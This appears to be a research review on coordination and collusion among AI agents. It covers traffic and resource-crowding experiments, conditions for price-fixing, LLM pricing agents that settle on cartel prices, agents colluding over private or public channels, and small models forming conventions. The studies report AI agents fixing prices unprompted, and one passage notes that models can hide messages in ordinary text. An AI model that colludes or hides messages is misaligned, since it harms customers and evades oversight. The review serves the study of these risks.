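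Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, gave a small version of this problem to groups of three or four commercial language models that ran in data centres. When four agents competed for two units of a resource, groups of larger models asked for more than was available in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and groups of smaller models did so in 53.8 per cent. The figure would be 31.25 per cent if each agent tossed a fair coin to decide whether to ask. But the runs also differed in the personalities described in the agents' instructions and in how the researchers added randomness, so the effect of model size remains uncertain.

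Mori and Johnson use the variance formula to explain the failures, but their measurements suggest a different cause in some groups. They told three agents to be optimistic, and the group overloaded a one-unit resource in 89 per cent of rounds. The agents' diversity, measured from the correlations between their choices, was close to its maximum, which means *r* was small. The agents asked too often, in around 90 per cent of rounds. Three independent agents asking that often would overload the resource 97 per cent of the time. The variance formula holds the average fixed, so it doesn't capture a bias that all the copies share.

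### Johnson's seven small models

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) used much smaller models to represent devices such as phones, cars and hospital monitors. Seven agents competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. They ran on six models of 124 to 410 million parameters, with two of the agents running on the same model.

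In each round, a model received recent demand as a list of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicted the next one. Software outside the model added up the probabilities of all the digits within capacity to forecast whether there would be room. An adjustable number, called the agent's disposition, determined how far the agent followed or opposed that forecast. A weighted coin toss then decided whether the agent asked for the resource.

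Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

| Level | Agents | Overload when the resource is scarce | How Johnson obtained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin tosses | Lowest | Calculation |
| 2 | Identical models that learn | Highest | Calculation |
| 3 | Different models that don't learn | Intermediate | Simulation |
| 4 | Different models that learn | High | Simulation |
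| 5 | As level 4, with the ability to sense and join groups | Lower than level 4 | Simulation |

When the resource could serve only two agents, sensing groups reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points compared with level 4. The seven agents typically split into two opposing groups of three and one loner, which prevented them from all asking at once. Once capacity reached four, levels 4 and 5 did best, and at higher capacities they almost eliminated overload. The ranking changed when capacity was about half the number of agents, and at a similar point in groups of 11 and 15. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps, and that a designer can know this ratio before any device ships.

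Under scarcity, however, the winner was level 1, a coin toss rather than a language model. Johnson's table describes level 1 as identical models, but the method section defines it as an independent coin toss with probability *C*/*N*, where *C* is the capacity and *N* the number of agents. A device would need both numbers to use that rule, and the other agents had neither. Level 2, which also assumes identical models, did worst. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to "run identical cheap firmware", but that advice holds only if the firmware randomises independently with the right probability.

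The crossover near one half may also have little to do with intelligence. Suppose seven agents each toss a fair coin to decide whether to request a unit, whatever the capacity. With two units available, they cause an overload 77 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for coins weighted to *C*/*N*. With five units, the figures are 6 and 36 per cent. The fair coin does better once capacity passes half the population because its average demand stays at 3.5. Johnson reports something similar at level 5, where average demand stayed at about three or four even when there was room for more.

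The study also calls some agents highly successful when they rarely got the resource, because it counts holding back during an overload as a win. At a capacity of one, the best-placed group at level 5 won 84.2 per cent of rounds, but the resource was overloaded in 91.5 per cent, so most of these wins must have come from holding back.

Johnson argues that the experiment directly represents AI on devices because its groups and models are small. But it ran on a data-centre processor, not on physical devices, and the ability to sense groups came from an added layer of hand-written code. The models only had to continue a list of digits, whereas the assistants now on phones can follow instructions and use tools. The experiment is a clear example of agents interfering with one another, but a manufacturer can't use it to decide which model to install.

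### A traffic warning that caused the jam

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tests copies of one model that all receive the same message. Fifty agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model in a data centre, chose between two identical roads each day for 60 days. If *n* of the *N* drivers take a road, the trip lasts 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, so each trip takes 60 minutes when the drivers split evenly. Each agent received the rules, its own recent trips and a daily message. The researchers ran each version of the experiment ten times.

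| Daily message | Agents on the busier road | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel times | 73% | 71 min |
| A tip naming yesterday's less-crowded road | 63% | 64 min |
| The tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 96% | 95 min |

Almost all the agents changed roads every day when they got no message, so the jam moved too. With the warning, almost all stayed on the crowded road because they predicted that the others would leave it. When 47 cars were on one road and three on the other, any driver on the busy road could have cut the trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. The jam persisted when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days.

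Ezaki and colleagues separate the cost into two parts. If *f* is the share of drivers who choose yesterday's less-crowded road, the average trip takes

60 + 160[(*f̄* − ½)² + Var(*f*)]

minutes. The first term in the square brackets measures a lasting bias towards one choice, and Var(*f*) measures variation from day to day. With the warning, *f̄* was 0.04, so the bias alone added about 34 minutes. As with the optimistic agents at the bar, a shared tendency did more damage than day-to-day swings.

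Over many days this counts as coordination, because each tip depended on what all the drivers had done the day before. But one test shows the effect of the agents' similarity on a single day. After 30 days of giving the agents only travel times, the researchers switched to the tip and warning. On the day of the switch, no agent in any of the five runs chose the less-crowded road. Each decision came from a separate call to the model, with no messages between agents.

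The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning lengthened trips by about 3 minutes for groups running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and by about 5 minutes for groups running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither got stuck on one road. GPT-5.4 mini didn't get stuck either when it reasoned before answering, although the warning still lengthened its trips. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, with its normal amount of reasoning, got stuck even when it received only the tip. The instructions in every version asked agents to consider how others might react, which probably encouraged them to second-guess the message.

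People did much better, averaging about 62 minutes per trip in twelve groups of 20, with or without the warning. Some habitually followed the tip and others avoided it, so their choices roughly cancelled out. In groups of five people and fifteen agents, the people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80. If agents like these drove for real owners, the agents' similarity would give those owners slower trips and other drivers faster ones.

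### When does variety among models help?

Using several models can reduce crowding on a shared resource, provided the models respond differently to the same input. Suppose the 1,000 chargers from the first example are split equally among several unrelated models, with a correlation of 0.1 between chargers that share a model and none between the others. Demand exceeds capacity 37 per cent of the time with one model, 25 per cent with four and 15 per cent with ten. Adding a second or third model therefore helps, but much less than making each charger's choice independent would.

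The benefit of using different models could be even smaller, because models from different companies may share training methods or react to a tariff in the same way. If every model correctly identifies midnight as the cheapest time to charge, using more models does little to spread out the charging.

Different physical conditions can keep even simple devices from acting in step. *Safe control of thermostatically controlled loads with installed timers* (2013) describes air conditioners and similar appliances that switch on and off at different moments, so their total power demand stays nearly constant. A sudden change to all their temperature settings temporarily puts their cycles in step despite their different conditions, and demand swings up and down.

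Variety can also make a group's response to prices more predictable. Hirth's paper on home batteries explains that identical batteries may all switch to whichever hour is slightly cheaper, as the street's batteries did when the cheap hour moved. A mixed group has a single predictable response to each set of prices, so retailers can plan for it.

The same reasoning applies to backup systems, where the danger is that devices fail together. Suppose two monitors watch a patient and each misses 1 per cent of emergencies. If their errors are independent, both miss one emergency in 10,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss about one in 200. In general, the chance that both miss is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each monitor's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors. Two copies of one model could therefore be poor backups for each other, even if each is accurate.

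A mixture of models is a disadvantage when devices need to do the same thing, such as pull to the same side for the ambulance in Hammond and colleagues' experiment. It can also make it harder for devices to predict one another at a junction.

Manufacturers can avoid some crowding without using different models. *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads* (Bendtsen and Sridharan, 2013) proves that identical heating or cooling units can drift back out of sync without a central controller or communication, if each follows a suitable rule. Random choices can also reduce crowding. In the road game, 50 drivers who each tossed a fair coin would average 60.8 minutes, less than any of the GPT-5.4 mini groups in the main experiment. Cars with identical software could all pull to the same side for an ambulance and still choose randomly between two equally good roads.

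## When does coordination become collusion?

When drivers all avoid the same road, they delay one another. Agents can also coordinate to profit at someone else's expense, as the street's batteries did when they held back power to keep the evening price high. This collusion would be hard to sustain, because any one battery could earn more by selling while the others held back. We can use economists' standard account of when sellers resist that temptation to judge which devices could plausibly collude.

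### What stops a seller from undercutting the others?

Suppose only two houses on the street have batteries. If both hold power back, each earns *C* = 10 pence an evening. If both sell freely, each earns *N* = 6. If only one sells freely, it earns *D* = 15. Selling freely pays better on any single evening, so the only reason to hold back is the prospect of earning more on later evenings.

Suppose each battery's model holds back until the other one cheats, and then sells freely every evening from then on. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the model puts on the next evening's money compared with tonight's. Holding back for good is worth *C* + *dC* + *d*²*C* and so on, which adds up to *C*/(1 − *d*). Cheating tonight is worth *D* now and *N* on every later evening. Restraint pays if

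*C*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *D* + *dN*/(1 − *d*)

which rearranges to

*d* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*)

With these numbers, *d* must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56, for restraint to last. A battery that cheats gains 5 pence once and then loses 4 pence every evening, so holding back earns more if future evenings carry enough weight. The value of *d* also depends on the chance that the batteries will meet again. If a model weights the next evening's money at 95 per cent of tonight's, but there is only an even chance that the other battery will still be in the market, *d* is 0.475, which is too low.

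Collusion therefore needs a gain from joint restraint (*C* must exceed *N*), some way to notice a cheat, and future losses large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend the condition to sellers who notice cheating only some of the time. If a rival notices with probability ρ,

*d* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/[*D* − *C* + ρ(*C* − *N*)]

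If the other battery detects every deviation, the threshold for *d* is 5/9, as before. If it detects half of them, *d* must be at least 0.71, and if it detects one in ten, at least 0.93.

Extra sellers usually make collusion harder too. In the textbook case, *n* sellers of an identical product share the monopoly profit equally. Any of them could take all of it for one round by cutting its price slightly, and open competition leaves no profit. The condition is then *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. A battery holds too little charge to take over a whole market in one evening, so its threshold could be quite different.

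### Programs that learned to keep prices high

For a long time, economists could only speculate about whether pricing software would find such strategies by itself. In the best-known test, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two simple learning programs in a simulated market and let each choose among 15 prices, round after round. The programs had no instruction to collude, no knowledge of the market and no way to send messages.

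Each program used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(*s*, *a*) estimates the long-run profit from charging price *a* after last round's prices *s*. After each round the program updates one entry:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α)Q(*s*, *a*) + α[π + δ max Q(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here π is the profit the program has just earned, *s′* is the new pair of prices, α is the speed of learning, and δ is the weight on the next round, the same as *d* above. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks at random to explore, less often over time.

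The programs ended up with 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have earned over competition. High prices alone don't prove collusion, since a program that has learned badly might also overcharge. But Calvano and colleagues also found that the programs punished price cuts. After one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised them again. When the researchers lowered the weight on future profits from 0.95 to 0.35, the share of the extra profit fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent, and programs with no memory of past prices earned little more than competitive profits. The repeated-game condition predicts both results.

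The dispute is about how long the programs take to learn. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, or 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. The programs started raising prices much earlier, and the researchers had deliberately picked slow learners to find out where the learning would end up, but they acknowledge that the time scale is an open issue.

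*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a further objection, that competitors might exploit such programs. Calvano and colleagues found little to exploit once training was complete, but left open what a clever rival could do during training. A company could avoid that period by training its program in a simulator before release. The program would then face rivals it had not trained with, and the Hanabi players' trouble with unfamiliar partners suggests that its learned behaviour might not carry over.

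*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both firms in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This pattern fits collusion between the programs better than software that is simply good at pricing, though it doesn't show what the programs were doing.

### Language models settle on high prices much faster

A language model has already been trained on text about price wars before it sets its first price. Keppo and colleagues had two copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model compete in a market like Calvano's. The agents weren't given the demand formula, but each received up to 100 rounds of its own results and its rival's prices, along with the pricing plan it had written the round before. Prices converged in all ten runs, after an average of 195 rounds, including the 100 rounds of near-identical prices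 that the researchers required to count a run as settled. The agents charged $1.80 on average, compared with $1.47 under competition and about $1.92 for a monopoly.

These agents were prompted to care about future profits. When both were prompted to consider only the current round, they charged the competitive price, which suggests that the high prices depended on concern for future profits and weren't simply a mistake. Prices were 10 per cent above the competitive level when only one agent was prompted to care about future profits, and 7 per cent above it when only one could see its rival's past prices.

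Keppo and colleagues also tested larger groups. They compared every price with the $1.47 that two competing sellers would charge, and found that five agents charged only 3 per cent more. But competition should get tougher as sellers join, so the benchmark for five agents should be lower than $1.47. The competitive prices in this table come from the study's own demand formula, assuming its settings stayed the same for every group.

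| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Excess | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% | Not within 1,000 |

Three agents did best, and their $2.00 is exactly what a monopoly would charge for three products under the same formula. Five agents never settled, and their $1.51 is the average across runs of the lowest final price. So a fifth seller seems to have prevented a stable cartel without bringing prices down to the competitive level.

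A language model paired with a Q-learning program didn't reach stable high prices. But a 32-billion-parameter model paired with a 14-billion-parameter one reached prices 21 per cent too high, almost as high as with two identical copies. This took 458 rounds, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. Devices from different makers could therefore still collude if they ran reasonably similar language models, although the two models in this pair are several times the size of those now on phones.

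Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) tested AI sellers with and without a private chat channel. Three to eight agents sold a product with the same wholesale cost for all, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With the channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

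The finding about the public board is more relevant to devices, because almost any online market has such a board. Sellers can use their listings to communicate implicitly with each other as well as to make offers to customers. Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion on their own, because sellers with identical costs would also match under fierce competition, at a price just above wholesale. Anthropic classes the behaviour as collusion without giving the prices. A stronger test would force one agent to undercut the rest and record whether they punished it.

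Copies of one model don't always cooperate, either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The agents could talk beforehand. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### What agents do with a private channel

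Those agents were all competing for profit, but *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents collude inside a team that is supposed to cooperate. The teams did jobs such as dividing up software tasks or moving patients and supplies between hospitals. All the agents could talk on a public channel. The researchers picked two agents at random and gave them a private channel too, without suggesting what to use it for.

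Nakamura and colleagues found that 11 of the 19 models they tested (57.89 per cent) colluded unprompted. This is a share of models, so it doesn't mean that agents colluded in 58 per cent of conversations. They calculated how much reward each agent missed by not making its best available choice, and compared the pair's average shortfall with that of the rest of the team, with and without the private channel. A model counted as colluding if the channel shifted this comparison in the pair's favour by any amount.

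If the channel had no effect, roughly half the models would pass that test by luck, and the chance of 11 or more out of 19 passing would be nearly one in three. According to an appendix to the study, the average gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Collusive talk did rise reliably, by about half a point on a scale of 0 to 5, as scored by another language model. Some of that talk was innocent. In one example, an agent told its partner which task it was taking and suggested they avoid duplicating work.

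Nakamura and colleagues reran one model, GPT-4.1 mini, with 50 random starting points instead of 10, and this time the pair gained a real advantage. They had chosen that model because its first result was high, so they treat the finding as exploratory. They also report that smaller models tended to gain more from the private channel than larger ones, but there was no clear effect on average, so that pattern could easily be noise. The channel also gave the pair an extra way to talk, so some of any gain might come from better communication rather than secrecy.

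When the researchers told the pair to put its own reward first, 15 of the 19 models gained. Success then depended heavily on which agents colluded. In the hospital task, groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually succeeded, while groups of ordinary departments often failed. A home hub that decides which appliance may draw power is in a similar position to the supplies agent.

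The most blatant collusion in this literature comes from a simulated auction. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put three buyers and three sellers in a market for eight rounds. The price of each trade was halfway between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. The agents could message one another. Nobody told them to cooperate, but sellers soon proposed minimum prices and took turns at the best trades, with one writing "Let's rotate who gets the high bid".

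OpenAI's o3 model read the records and scored each game for illegality out of 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4, both made by xAI, and was 51 per cent for o3's own games. When chat between sellers was switched off, some sellers made deals with individual buyers instead. Six times, one seller running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 asked 40 while its partner bid 64, to make sure they matched and traded at 52.

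These scores measure only what the agents wrote. The post doesn't compare prices with those in a market without chat, so it can't show how much the cartels cost anyone, and Nakamura and colleagues found that agents who plan to collude often fail to follow through. The models also all date from 2025. The auction is good evidence that models will propose price-fixing when they have a channel and profit is their only goal, but much weaker evidence of how well they carry it out. A chat record with no sign of collusion wouldn't prove that none took place, because other research has shown that models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

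### Are the models just following instructions?

The auction's prompt instructed each agent to maximise its profit and described it as only an execution algorithm, with another system handling risk checks. An agent that fixes prices under those instructions is arguably doing its job, as are the pricing agents in the other experiments. On this view, the experiments show that the prompts were careless but reveal very little about the models.

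The objection is right about where the evidence is strong. Agents told to maximise long-run profit colluded readily, while agents told to help a team mostly didn't, even when they had a private channel. Keppo and colleagues stopped the high prices by telling the agents to think only about the current round. GPT-5 mini, which they used as a check, also responded to an instruction to avoid collusion.

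But agents can collude without disobeying instructions. Customers pay the higher price whether or not the agent had permission, and telling a human sales manager to raise profits doesn't give them permission to fix prices with competitors. Maximising profit is a normal business goal. The models themselves turned it into a price-fixing plan, and someone who tested one agent alone with that goal would have seen nothing wrong.

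Rewording the prompt doesn't obviously prevent collusion. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) reports a small test in which two agents based on Google's Gemini decided how much to make of two products. A prompt about outperforming the competitor led to a partial division of the market after five rounds. A blander prompt about efficiency led to a complete division after two, with each firm dominating one product. The result is a reason for caution but weak evidence, because both prompts still asked for maximum profit and one short comparison could have gone either way by chance.

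In a fleet, it is also possible that no person wrote the harmful instruction. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an automatic process that developed a shared instruction for two pricing agents. The process started with no extra instruction and revised the text over several rounds of trials in simulated markets. The optimized prompts led to stable collusion between the agents, which could coordinate through their prices without exchanging messages. If a vendor tuned a prompt this way to raise its customers' earnings and then sent it to every device, it could accidentally create a cartel.

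### Which devices could collude?

No published experiment has tested this on real phones or household devices. Researchers can at least use the repeated-game condition to decide what to examine, because each kind of agent has a different weak point.

| Agents | Who would gain | Who would pay | What is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants that set prices for small sellers | The sellers | Their customers | Future losses, if sellers come and go |
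| Assistants shopping for the same product | The buyers | The shop | Noticing a cheat, since purchases are private |
| Assistants bidding in online auctions | The bidders | The person selling | Future losses, since the same bidders rarely meet again |
| Assistants negotiating for a buyer and a seller | Their vendor, if it earns a fee on each deal | One or both owners | The gain from restraint, unless training rewards closing deals |
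| Batteries selling power on one street | Battery owners | Neighbours without batteries | Telling a cheat from a normal change in price |

The situation of small sellers is closest to the experiments. Suppose the few window cleaners in a town each use a phone assistant that checks the others' advertised prices every morning and suggests a price for the day. The same businesses compete every day, the prices are public, and each owner wants to earn more over the year. The assistant would need a record of past prices, which the app would have to store because Gemini Nano keeps nothing between requests. Most such apps probably would store one, because a price history has honest uses.

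Shopping assistants are more likely to be victims of collusion than participants. Someone who asks a phone to find the cheapest kettle wants a good price today, so the assistant puts almost no weight on the next round and has no reason to join a boycott. But millions of phones running the same model may share biases, such as a preference for whichever product comes first in a list. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a shopping platform and its sellers independently learn strategies that together exploit such biases. For example, without any agreement, the platform could charge more for the top position and the seller who bought it could raise its price, so the phones' owners would pay more.

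In negotiations, agents might work against their owners. Two assistants from one vendor, one acting for a tenant and the other for a landlord, would normally have nothing to gain by going easy on each other. That could change if the vendor earned a fee on every signed lease and trained its models to get leases signed. Both assistants might then learn to concede early, which would get their owners a quick deal but not necessarily a good one.

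The street's batteries meet most of the requirements. They are in the same market every evening, so *d* could easily be 0.99. With the profits used earlier, restraint is then profitable under the formula even if the others notice cheating only 1.3 per cent of the time. But the formula assumes no false alarms. When one battery in a hundred sells more than it should, the price barely moves, and a warm evening or a televised football match might move it further. If the batteries mistake such a change for cheating one evening in twenty, and respond by selling freely from then on, their restraint will last about twenty evenings on average. Calvano's programs avoided this by cooperating again after a period of punishment, and a language model might do the same.

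All of this assumes that each battery acts independently. If one company runs the batteries in a million homes, at 5 kilowatts each, it controls up to 5 gigawatts, about as much as several large power stations. It can hold power back with a single change to its software. Because no battery would undercut the others, this would work without monitoring or the threat of a price war. Neighbours without batteries would still pay more.

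## Are small models capable enough to coordinate?

To keep the evening price high, a battery's model has to detect when a neighbour undercuts it and respond in a way that makes this unprofitable. The language models that kept prices high in Keppo and colleagues' experiments had 14 or 32 billion parameters. Most models on phones use between 1 and 4 billion for any one request, so it is reasonable to doubt that they could do the same.

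Many kinds of coordination don't require a very capable model. Chargers that all start at midnight are only following a schedule, which a mechanical timer could do. To copy its neighbours, a device has to observe what they did and tend to do the same. Coordination is hardest when a device's best action depends on what the others are about to do, especially when they should do different things, such as taking turns on an overloaded transformer. The device then needs some way to predict how the others will behave, unless its designer has built in a rule that makes this unnecessary.

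### Following the majority

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) measured how strongly language models copy a group. Each simulated agent supported one of two options with meaningless names, and the group started evenly split. A program picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the other agents' choices and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them to agree.

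Let *m* be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

P(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)]

where β is the majority force. Suppose 60 per cent of the group supports the first option, so *m* is 0.2. An agent with a β of 0 ignores the others and picks that option half the time. With a β of 1 it picks it 60 per cent of the time, and with a β of 3, 77 per cent. A small lead tends to grow only if β is above 1. Below that, opinion keeps wandering around an even split.

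Complete agreement takes a stronger pull. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of *N* agents therefore has about *N*e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment, and this falls below one when

β > ½ ln *N*

For 50 agents the threshold is about 2.0. Most models also followed the majority less closely as the list grew longer. Each of these models has a critical group size, above which agreement would take impractically long.

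| Model | Critical group size | Majority force needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 1,000 | More than 3.5 |

Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, never reached agreement in 20 runs with 50 agents. Across the models, the critical group size for agreement rose roughly exponentially with scores on a general knowledge test. Extending that trend to weaker models would suggest that phone models can agree only in very small groups. But the only model in the study with a published size had 70 billion parameters, so there are no measurements for models close to phone size.

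The threshold also applies only to full agreement. Under the same formula, a very large group with a β of 1.5 never agrees completely but settles with about 93 per cent of its members on one side. If devices are choosing when to draw power, having 93 per cent of them start at once is almost as bad as having all of them do so.

Few devices receive a list of every other device's choices, although an app that displayed the most popular charging hour would give them much the same information. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place" but do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

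### Conventions among small models

Household devices are more likely to meet a few others at a time. Researchers study this situation with the naming game, in which randomly paired agents each propose a name for something and gain points if the names match. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran the game with groups of 24 agents and ten possible names in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). Each agent was given a record of its last five encounters but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one name by the time each agent had played about 30 times. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

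In the naming game, some names won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first move. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that this collective preference gets stronger in larger groups. With one pair of words, groups of GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word in 60 per cent of runs with three agents, 98 per cent with 100 and practically all with 1,000. Larger groups found it harder to agree in the majority experiment, but each agent there had to read a longer list, whereas an agent in the naming game reads five past encounters regardless of group size.

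The smallest of these models had about 14 billion parameters. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the naming game on twelve open models, nine of which had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Seven of those nine formed a convention in at least 90 per cent of runs, and Qwen3-4B did so in every run.

In the five cases with detailed records, the small models matched in every one of their first 20 encounters, always on the first name in the list. All the agents had received the same list in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled it separately for each agent, those five groups needed 75 to 129 encounters to form a convention instead of 50, the fewest the test could register. They still settled on the same name as before, so the models seem to share a preference for it.

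Much of this agreement is therefore correlated behaviour. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) raises a related objection to Flint and colleagues' results for large groups. If every run ends with the same word, the group never had a real alternative, and the outcome isn't a convention in the usual sense. The distinction makes little immediate difference for a shared transformer, but it does affect the remedy, because cutting the link between devices would not remove a preference they all started with.

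The small models were also sensitive to how the prompt was written. Llama 3.1 8B never formed a convention under the standard instructions but always did when told to be self-interested. Phi-3 mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, formed one in 90 per cent of runs when Bin Tareaf described the agent's character in a sentence, but in none when the same description was presented as a table. A tester who tried only one prompt could easily conclude that a model always coordinates or never does.

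Reaching agreement can require very little capability from a model if ordinary software handles the other steps. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a program keeps a list of words for each agent. A speaker offers a word from its list, and the listener's model is shown the listener's list and answers yes or no. After a yes, both agents delete every other word. After a no, the program adds the word to the listener's list if it is new. Groups of 150 agents running on Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B settled on a single word from 10,000 options.

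The listener is supposed to say yes only to a word it already has. Let π be the probability that it accepts a familiar word and φ the probability that it wrongly accepts a new one. When two words remain in a large group, De Nobili and colleagues show that the group moves towards agreement if

3π − 2φ > 1

A model that rejects a fifth of familiar words and accepts half of the new ones still passes, with a score of 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.4. A few lines of code that check the list without any AI would score 3. A phone model can easily reach a convention this way, and so can much simpler devices.

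### When agents need to do different things

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a task in which being alike is a handicap for agents, whereas agreeing on a name rewards it. Ten agents each guess a whole number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

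Suppose the target is 53 and all ten agents guess 5. The total is 50, which is too low, so they all move up to 6. The total is now 60, so they all move back down. Identical agents can go on like this indefinitely, because their total is always a multiple of ten. To hit 53, seven of them could stay at 5 while the other three move to 6.

Riedl looked for signs of such complementary behaviour with a measure called synergy, which is information that two agents provide together but neither provides alone. Suppose the group's total rises whenever one of two agents has guessed high and the other low, and falls whenever both have guessed high or both low. If each agent is equally likely to guess high or low, one agent's guess by itself tells an observer nothing about what comes next, but the two together settle it. More generally, if *A* and *B* are the two agents' current guesses and *F* is what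 happens next,

I(*A*, *B*; *F*) = unique to *A* + unique to *B* + shared + synergy

Shared information is what an observer could learn from either agent. Riedl estimated the synergy for every pair, with *F* as the pair's next guesses, and compared it with the same calculation on shuffled records to remove patterns that arise by chance. Riedl also tested whether the group's total error predicted its own future better than the summed contributions of the individual guesses did.

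Groups running on GPT-4.1 showed synergy on both tests. Riedl then tried four other models under three sets of instructions: the rules alone, the rules plus a persona (an invented character with a job and personality), and the rules plus a persona and advice to think about what the other agents might do. The table shows the share of groups that found the target.

| Instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
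|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 11% | 53% | 60% | 51% |
| Persona | 14% | 59% | 75% | 71% |
| Persona and advice to consider others | 5.5% | 61% | 71% | 58% |

The two Llama models come from the same generation, so the gap between them is good evidence that size mattered here. Most groups of the smaller model kept swinging between too high and too low. When given only the rules, 86 per cent of the smaller model's groups contained agents with measurably distinct habits, compared with 68 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter model. But the differences between the smaller model's agents rarely compensated for one another.

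The synergy measure separates the models less clearly than the success rates do. When Riedl pooled the results across groups, the test on pairs was positive for all four models in the table, including the smallest. The test on the group's total was negative for Llama 3.1 8B and also for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved the task most often. So a positive synergy score is not enough to show that a group can coordinate successfully.

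The task also has a simple solution that doesn't require agents to reason about each other. If each agent moves its guess by one in the right direction with a probability of one in ten, about one agent moves per round and the total gradually approaches the target. A designer who knew the rough size of the group could program this rule into even the cheapest device. Llama 3.1 8B's failure shows only that it didn't find a workable strategy by itself, and it might still be able to follow one it was given.

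Newer small models have similar trouble. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told copies of a model that the other players ran the same model, then had them play single-round games without communicating. The eleven open models had 1 to 14 billion parameters. A score of 1 means the best joint result, −1 the worst, and 0 the result of a standard equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. When a game had several equilibria, the researchers used the one with the lowest joint payoff, so a small positive score isn't very impressive.

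Most of the small models scored above zero in two-player games that rewarded matching. In a game that rewarded choosing differently, three versions of Google's Gemma, with 4, 9 and 12 billion parameters, scored below −0.5. They would have done much better by choosing at random with suitable odds. Two copies that reason alike have no obvious way to decide which should go first. The same problem arises when chargers share a crowded transformer, so limited ability does not prevent peaks in demand.

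Size did not reliably predict performance among the open models. Mistral 7B did better overall than DeepSeek-R1 14B in the two-player games. In games between teams of two or three agents, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 E4B, a 2026 model with effectively 4 billion parameters, scored best. Gemma 4 E4B scored between 0 and 0.49 with two possible actions, depending on the type of game, and between −0.12 and 0.24 with three.

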